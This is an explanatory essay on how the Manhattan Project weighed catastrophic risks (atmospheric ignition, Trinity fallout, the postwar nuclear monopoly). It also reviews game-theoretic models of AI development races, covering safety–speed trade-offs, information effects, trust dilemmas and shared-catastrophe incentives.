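In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Compton later recalled thinking, when he heard the idea, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

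Hans Bethe, who led theoretical work at Los Alamos, and later Emil Konopinski showed that it could not happen. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how fast burning air would gain energy. The authors deliberately exaggerated this. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they collided hard enough, and that each reaction released as much energy as the most productive one they thought likely.
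2. Estimate how fast the air would lose energy. Electrons in very hot air give off radiation, and because air is transparent to it, the energy escapes.
3. Compare the two. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. At about 100 billion degrees, losses were only about 1.6 times gains.
4. Ask whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be more than 100 metres across, which would take the complete fission of over 1,000 tonnes of material. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

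The report concluded that a self-propagating reaction was not "likely" to start, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. It also said that its argument was complex, lacked good experimental data and needed more work. Even so, the physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, judges that the report "fairly definitively refuted" the danger.

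Kent is more critical of a figure that Compton gave years later, when he told the writer Pearl Buck that the project would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than about three in a million. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. Even a risk that small amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths in a world population of about 2.3 billion, without counting future generations.

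Ord's main concern is how the scientists checked their work. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. In 1954 Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. Its scientists predicted the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield five megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute. Ord suggests a second team should have analysed the ignition problem independently, and another group should have made the best case against going ahead.

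### Radiation and the test deadline

Groves ordered the first test, codenamed Trinity, for 16 July 1945, so that President Truman would know whether the bomb worked when he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. It rained in the New Mexico desert that night, and rain could bring dangerous concentrations of radioactive fallout down on the people living nearby. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) recounts that the leaders delayed the explosion from 4:00 to about 5:30 in the morning. Waiting made the test less secret, since more people would be awake to see the flash, but the leaders still held it on 16 July.

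The scientists had prepared for fallout. In May they rehearsed by blowing up about 100 tons of TNT with radioactive material threaded through it, and they had 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles ready to evacuate people. But two days before the test, the project's doctors raised the level at which they would evacuate people to 15 roentgens an hour and set the exposure limit at 75 roentgens over two weeks. The limit for an American nuclear worker today is about 5 roentgens a year.

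Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away. Nobody ordered an evacuation, because the high readings appeared to come from uninhabited land. The next day the doctors found a couple and their young grandson living about a mile from the canyon, and left them there. The project later estimated that the family had received about 49 roentgens over six weeks, and some fallout had probably washed into their drinking water. Louis Hempelmann, who was responsible for radiological safety, said decades later, "We were just damn lucky." A National Cancer Institute study in 2020 found that the doses were too uncertain to firmly estimate how many cancers the test caused.

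Two of the men who helped assemble the Trinity bomb, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died within a year of the test. Each was experimenting by hand with a plutonium core when it briefly sustained a chain reaction and gave off a burst of radiation. Daghlian had dropped a metal brick onto the core, and Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so the race cannot fully explain them, though the laboratory's staff may have kept habits they formed while hurrying to build the bomb.

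Carr, who works at Los Alamos and is generous to the project, finds it impressive that the test was as safe as it was, given the deadline and how little anyone knew. The leaders gained speed mostly by spending money. They developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time and tried several ways of enriching uranium in parallel. They insisted on a full test of the plutonium design, and used the uranium bomb without a full test only after testing every component. But they made little use of independent judgment. The doctors could advise but had, in Carr's words, "no real authority", and the families who lived under the fallout had no say.

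### Four years of monopoly

The United States used its first two bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. They had killed about 100,000 people by mid-November. Japan surrendered within days of the second bombing, but historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week.

After that, the United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but for most of that time it had very few weapons. The American figures below come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

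| Year | American weapons | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

In August 1945 Groves expected to have three or four more bombs in September and another three in October. After the war, many of the scientists went home and the plutonium reactors developed faults. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that no bomb was ready for use. In mid-1948 it still took 39 men more than two days to assemble one, and the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry it.

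The monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet policy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American bomb made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, since he did not want to look intimidated. On this view, the bomb may have helped keep the Berlin crisis from becoming a war, although nobody can show what Stalin would have done without it.

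The American success also pushed the Soviet Union to move faster. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project top priority. He already had detailed information from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one tested at Trinity. Groves had expected the American monopoly to last as long as 20 years. Two of the government's chief scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had correctly guessed in 1944 that it would last three or four.

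The United States tried to trade its lead for a settlement. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. America would give up its bombs once the system was in place, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude from these negotiations that radical plans for international control can attract broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". Policy in those years looked to them more like muddling through than grand strategy.

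### The argument for preventive war

Another way to keep the monopoly was to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Groves came close to recommending this in January 1946, when he wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war if Stalin refused international control. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said around 1950 that if the United States was going to bomb the Russians tomorrow, it might as well do so today.

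Marc Trachtenberg found that such thinking was surprisingly common among officials and officers. His article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) takes its title from the idea that the American lead was losing value over time. It is hard to measure how common the idea was, because few officials stated it openly. Gentile, writing about air force planning, explains that leaders were often cryptic because striking first offended a powerful American ideal.

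The government rejected preventive war partly because it did not expect to win quickly. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee judged that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

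*NSC-68*, a secret policy review of April 1950, raised the same military objection and added political ones. It warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that even more people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September as a weapon of dictators. That month, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

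In 1946, when no other country could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, the United States had only nine bombs. By the time the American stockpile reached the hundreds, the Soviet Union had a few bombs of its own.

American leaders faced the same kind of closing window as Moltke in 1914, but they were much more confident about a long contest. The United States had by far the largest economy in the world. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan argued publicly that patient containment would eventually break up or soften Soviet power. A government that believed this had much less reason to gamble than Germany or Japan had.

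### What does the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of an AI race what the United States would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China, a lead he considers quite plausible. China would then know that AGI is possible, know a good deal about how to build it, and have an urgent reason to catch up. In the meantime, the United States could try to cripple the Chinese projects by hacking or air strikes, share or license the technology, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern wants supporters to say which they have in mind and why they expect a real government to go through with it.

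Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same thing once Germany was out of the race. Von Neumann's proposal could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but it was never going to happen. The record of 1945 to 1949 largely supports Gwern's view. The United States offered a bargain that failed, refused to attack, and lost its monopoly in four years. It still had a far larger arsenal than the Soviet Union, and perhaps some protection for Western Europe.

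Defenders of an AI sprint can reply that an advanced AI could speed up AI research, whereas a bomb does not help anyone design the next bomb. In an intelligence explosion, even a constant one-year lead would mean an ever larger gap in capability. The American lead in bombs also grew, from 2 to 170, but a few Soviet bombs were enough to make an attack on the Soviet Union far more dangerous. A large gap in AI might not lose its value so easily.

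The reply fails if the rival steals or copies the leader's systems, as the Soviet Union did through Fuchs. It also leaves open what the winner would do. Gwern dismisses the idea of asking the AGIs for a way out, because the winner may be unwilling to carry out the workable plans they find. A sufficiently advanced AI might find options Truman never had, such as a way to disable a rival's programme without killing anyone. But an advocate who counts on this is relying on a plan nobody can yet describe, and the rival would still have nuclear weapons.

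## A model of teams that trade safety for speed

The leaders of the Manhattan Project accepted some dangers that a slower programme could have avoided. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much danger of this kind competition creates, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its model includes the rival's choices, which the sprint-or-patience calculation took as given.

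### The rules of the race

The race works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels make no difference to this.
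5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. In terms of the earlier calculation, where a loss was worth 0 and a catastrophe minus C, e = 1/(1 + C). An official who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe has C = 0 and so e = 1, while C = 1 gives e = 0.5.

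The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. If μ = 1, dropping all precautions makes up the full gap in capability between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If μ = 4, it makes up only a quarter of that gap, and capability mostly decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. Real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

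### Three states of knowledge

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

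s = μ/(en).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so whenever this formula or either of the next two gives a larger number, the team takes full precautions.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. The balance is harder to find, because stronger rivals also take more precautions. A cut of ε lifts a team past every rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting gain equal to cost gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

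s(x) = x/(en − e + 1).

Weaker teams take fewer precautions, but not so few that they overtake stronger ones. The strongest team always wins.

In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability. All that matters then is Δ, the distance between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ, which would give it a working AI with a probability below s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e) from the leader's success. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), and the highest safety level that meets this condition is

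s = Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, for example, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. The table shows it for two teams.

| μ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
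| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The first row is easy to check. With no information, both teams choose s = 1/2. With private information, each team chooses s = x/2. The winner's x is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1, which averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3. With public information, the winner's safety equals its lead, which also averages 1/3.

The third row is for C = 3, a value at which the earlier calculation ruled out a sprint. Two teams that know only their own strength still run a 47% risk of disaster. Neither wants that outcome, but each cuts corners because it expects the other to.

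### Why knowing more can be worse

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. With private information, the strongest possible team, with x = μ, chooses a safety level of μ/(en − e + 1), which is never higher than the μ/(en) that every team chooses without information. Weaker teams choose less. With public information, the lead averages μ/(n + 1), so the leader's safety averages at most μ/(e(n + 1)), which is also below μ/(en). A team that doesn't know where it stands has to weigh the risk of skimping on safety against the average benefit, but with information, some teams learn that they are in the position where skimping helps most.

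Teams may know about their rivals (public information) or only about themselves (private information), and which is more dangerous depends on μ and e. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which soon becomes unlikely as μ grows. With public information, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close, and close races remain fairly common as μ grows. At μ = 4 and e = 1, public information is therefore almost three times as dangerous as private information. When e and μ are both low, private information is more dangerous, because a runner-up that can see it is behind gives up easily. At e = 0.5, for example, a known lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

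Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the first row of the table becomes 80%, 83% and 83%. But adding teams can make the race safer when information is private and capability matters a lot, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

These results are about knowledge of capability. They don't show that rivals should avoid learning about each other's precautions, and rivals would need that knowledge to agree on a common standard. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreement. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once. A real laboratory could start careless and become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their next system was dangerous.

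### Adding luck

In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption for a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if m = 1, 77% if m = 6 and 98% if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

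More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety helps little when the outcome depends mostly on luck. Ignorance is still the safest condition. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is decisive enough. In one example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, this happens above m = 6. In a close race with public information, a fall in m quickly reduces the advantage of skimping, so both states become more careful. They adjust more slowly when information is private.

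Luck also makes weak states more dangerous. In the original model they take the fewest precautions but never win, so their carelessness harms nobody. Once luck can decide the race, a weak state may win and build the technology with few precautions. The danger grows if the loser also runs hazardous tests during the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find support in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk and the American effort had grown much larger. That fits the idea that actors race harder once they can see what their effort will achieve, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, and that alone may explain the growth.

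In another of the paper's cases, the US Air Force wrongly believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Compton had made a similar mistake about Germany in 1942. In both cases, the country that raced hardest was ahead but thought it was behind. The missile case is weak evidence about safety, however, because a country can build more missiles without taking fewer precautions with each one.

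### Who gambles, the leader or the laggard?

Economists have long argued that competitors who are behind should take more chances. Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe*, model two players who compete indefinitely, with each one's payoff at any moment depending on how far ahead it is. The players can choose how variable their progress is, but not how fast they progress on average. Patient players choose safe methods when they are well ahead and risky ones when they are well behind.

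Suppose a laboratory is one step behind with one round left, and the leader will advance one step. A conventional project would also move the laboratory forward one step, so it would lose. An unusual project would move it either forward three steps or back one, with equal probability. Both projects move the laboratory forward one step on average, but the unusual one gives it a 50% chance of winning.

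Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, so that one soon becomes dominant. Evenly matched rivals may therefore prefer bets that settle the contest early, even if neither expects those bets to speed up its progress.

But a high-variance strategy is not necessarily dangerous. A laboratory that invests in an untested research idea mostly risks its own money, while one that releases a powerful system without testing it endangers other people. Anderson and Cabral's result is about the first kind of gamble. It applies to the second only if a lagging laboratory gets its chance to catch up by skipping precautions.

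*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models that situation directly. Two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, try to use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or try a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is less than 1. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

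*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that the laggard waits until it has caught up if it doesn't much mind losing or has a low chance of winning with the technology it already has. If it minds losing a lot and its chance of winning is high, it gambles. In that case, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up, because it can reach the same performance with a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they may get caught, and those far behind give up. The runner most likely to cheat is a little way back and can win only by taking a short cut.

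A capable laggard can also make the leader less careful. If the leader expects the laggard to try something dangerous, it may hurry to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This is close to a common defence of racing in AI, that a careful developer should win before a careless one does.

This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that a close race is the most dangerous kind when information is public. The main reason is that the runner-up in their model never wins. When e is below 1 and the lead Δ is small, the runner-up chooses a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e, exactly Δ below the leader's, so it stays just short of catching up. Its low safety level affects the outcome only by putting pressure on the leader. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, either state can end the race in any period, so a laggard's low safety standards can directly cause a disaster.

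Other models differ on who races hardest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which lets companies pause, the company that is behind always races in one important equilibrium, while the leader sometimes stops. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han and colleagues modelled developers who could follow precautions or ignore them. Those who ignored them moved faster but risked a setback. The outcome depended heavily on the time needed to win, and developers who ignored safety tended to win when dominance was attainable soon. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han cite this model among those in which the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even though it raises the chance of harm. In their own experiment, they found signs that players took more risks after falling behind.

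In Polborn's (2025) model of the competitive development of dangerous technologies, position hardly matters. All competitors choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize much more than others, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels can last. Making the more cautious of two rivals even more cautious would therefore do little good. In this model, the danger comes mainly from having a second competitor, and further competitors make everyone less reckless.

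Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a different conclusion about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the chance that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they would be better off, on average, if AGI never arrived. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

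Polborn worked on both papers, so their disagreement about extra competitors probably comes from different assumptions rather than from differences between the researchers. Armstrong and colleagues found both effects in a single model. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether merging AI companies would make the race safer.

The models' conclusions about trailing teams are more consistent than they first appear. A trailing team has reason to gamble with safety if it badly wants to avoid losing and cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning. Japan's leaders gambled in 1941, although only the first condition clearly held. A leading team has reason to gamble when it believes a rival is close, even if it is wrong.

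### Does safety cost speed?

In all these models, a competitor can go faster or perform better by taking fewer precautions. Researchers sometimes call the performance lost to precautions a safety tax. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it instead reduces capability by k units, the race is the same as before with μ/k in place of μ. Halving the loss at μ = 1 and e = 1 therefore has the same effect as doubling μ, and the risks in the table fall from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 33% and 42%. If safety doesn't reduce capability, or increases it, every team chooses complete safety and the race creates no danger.

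Safety measures sometimes clearly do reduce speed. American nuclear weapons have had locks that prevent anyone from firing them without a code, and a lock can delay their use in a crisis. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower allowed commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, so that they could respond quickly to a Soviet invasion. He knew that this made an accidental war more likely. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how many weeks to test a finished system, or how many of their researchers and chips to assign to safety work.

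In other cases, an unsafe technology is less useful to the side that has it. Armies have rarely used biological weapons, and one proposed reason is that the weapons are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. Major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear the weapons would make terrible mistakes. When the American military rushed from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, flying accidents within the United States killed more than 15,000 people, many of whom would have been useful to the war effort.

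Some work on AI safety has also made products better. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's judgments of language models' answers to train the models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model without this training that was more than a hundred times its size. A developer that skipped the training to save time would have had a less useful product to sell.

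An unsafe system is likely to be slower to deploy or less useful when its failures show up early, they harm the developer or its customers, and people can refuse to use it. These conditions fit ordinary unreliability well but rare catastrophes badly, because a system may work well for months before it fails catastrophically, and much of the harm would fall on outsiders. When a laboratory uses its best system only for its own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would take place, there are no customers to refuse it, and the laboratory's staff may be in too much of a hurry to do so.

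Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety. This claim survives these objections because it holds even if some precautions pay for themselves. Companies can be expected to take those anyway, so the race affects only the rest. If only the last 15% of safety slowed a team down, the race could produce a risk of at most 15%, the same as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. That is lower than most of the percentages in the table, but very high for a catastrophe.

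Stafford and colleagues also modeled accidents that harm only the state that causes them. They found that competitors still took risks that left both worse off than if they had been able to commit to caution.

They also found that making a technology somewhat safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on waiting or using weaker versions. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead states that had been holding back to use their most powerful version, raising the total danger. This is less likely between bitter rivals, who may already be willing to deploy their most powerful systems. In that case, making those systems safer directly reduces the danger.

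## Whether a catastrophe that hits everyone restrains the racers

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more care when a disaster would be much worse than losing the race. Recent models disagree about whether a bad enough danger would stop a race altogether, as that result seems to imply. In one, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when states deploy AI. In others, a large enough catastrophe leads both sides to hold back, much as the fear of nuclear war has helped keep nuclear powers from attacking one another.

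### Why the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two states that can each deploy AGI whenever they choose. The first to deploy becomes the leader, the other becomes the follower, and the race is over. The result depends on five quantities:

- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- I is what the leader pays to deploy it.
- S is the follower's share of V. Tan puts it close to 0, because he expects the winner to dominate the loser.
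- π is the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises as safety research goes on for longer.
- D is the harm that an unsafe AGI does to each state.

The leader can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. The follower suffers the catastrophe just as the leader does, although it did nothing to cause it. The term (1 − π)D therefore drops out when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever

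V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

In Tan's model, states deploy once V passes this threshold. Whether deployment is worth its risk is a separate matter. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

If I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.8, states deploy once V exceeds 1.25, but deployment is worth the risk only when V exceeds 3.75 if D = 10, or 26.25 if D = 100. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and the higher threshold the "suicide region". There, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it would lose more by letting the other go first. At V = 3 and D = 10, for example, the leader expects −0.6 and the follower −2.

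A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the upper threshold and leaves the lower one unchanged. (The conclusion of the paper's Proposition 3 is right, but the proposition subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, so the difference that is supposed to increase with D actually decreases.) Even a state that refused to deploy at a loss would deploy earlier than is best for the two states together, because it would ignore the harm to its rival. Counting D twice, once for each state, raises the threshold at D = 10 to 6.25.

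Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so holding back is worth about 0. The threshold for striking is then (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance that a first strike succeeds. This threshold rises with D. Fear restrains a nuclear power because holding back keeps it safe, but holding back offers no safety in Tan's AGI race because the rival deploys anyway.

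### The saviour premium

So far both states have had the same chance of building a safe AGI. Suppose instead that a state puts its own chance at π_self and its rival's at π_rival. With S = 0, leading is better than following by

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". The catastrophe now matters again, but it pushes a state that thinks itself safer than its rival towards racing. With π_self = 0.8, π_rival = 0.7 and D = 10, the premium is 1, which covers the entire cost of deployment. The threshold falls to zero, so the state would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to stop its rival from deploying a riskier one. At D = 100 the premium is 10, so the people who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals.

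Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Each has defended his company's part in the race by pointing to someone less careful or less trustworthy, though they cannot all be the safest.

Conversely, a state that put its own chance of avoiding catastrophe at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8 would have a threshold of about 2.9 at D = 10, twice what it would be if it thought both projects had a 0.7 chance. The catastrophe therefore cancels out only when a state thinks the two projects are equally dangerous. People who run AI projects seldom think their rivals are more careful, so errors of judgment will mostly speed up the race.

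### When both sides can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues, models a different choice, in which two states competing to build superintelligence each decide once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). At W = 1, the payoffs are the same as in the sprint-or-patience calculation. The other variables are Δ, the leader's lead in capability, and σ, the amount of luck in the race.

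Roussel and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe at 15% when the winner has raced, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters this severe. The median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%. The model depends on how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. None of these surveys measured that, so the 15% is better read as an assumption than an estimate.

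A mutual pause in this model is also milder and safer than readers might expect, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence afterward, and there is no chance of catastrophe.

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, two equally capable states that both pause each have an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, but the added danger lowers its payoff to 0.45. If its rival races, a state gets about 0.13 by racing too and −0.06 by pausing. Each state therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

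For other values of C, three more outcomes are possible. The table shows where each one occurs when W = 1, according to the paper's formulas.

| Stable outcome | Equal states, σ = 0.1 | Equal states, σ = 0.2 | Leader ahead by 0.2, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 0.8 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | never | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | never |
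| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 2.2 | C above 3.6 |

Pausing is more attractive when luck matters more, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances of winning. (The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas somebody always wins.) A smaller prize has a similar effect. With W = 0.7 and equal states at σ = 0.1, mutual pausing can be stable once C reaches 0.8. A state with a clear lead may pause even if the laggard does not, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely.

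Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weak evidence that American and Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be even 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

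### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. A treaty in a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement because each party gains by breaking it. In a trust dilemma, the parties mainly need a way to check that the other side is complying.

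Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. A state that races because it thinks superintelligence would be militarily decisive should for the same reason expect the race to increase the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out where one dilemma turns into the other. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

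A country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The report summarizes this as a cost greater than the first-mover advantage, but the threshold in the formula is much lower. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the advantage A − B is 8, but c only has to exceed 2.

Mutual acceleration remains stable however large c is. If its rival accelerates, a country suffers c whatever it does, so c cancels out, just as D does in Tan's model. Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues about this case, but they differ over whether a country must expect its rival to accelerate.

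*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, gives a rule for how high the risk of catastrophe must be for the race to become a trust dilemma. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that an individual leader might value winning very highly, since advanced AI could greatly extend that leader's life.

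### What if nobody deploys?

Tan does not give a value to the case in which neither state deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to both, as it would be if nobody ever built AGI, and that each has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy. With the same numbers as before (I = 1, S = 0, π = 0.8), his thresholds mark the boundaries between different games.

| Value of a safe AGI, D = 10 | Value of a safe AGI, D = 100 | The game |
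|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Below 1.25 | Neither state wants to deploy |
| 1.25 to 3.75 | 1.25 to 26.25 | Trust dilemma |
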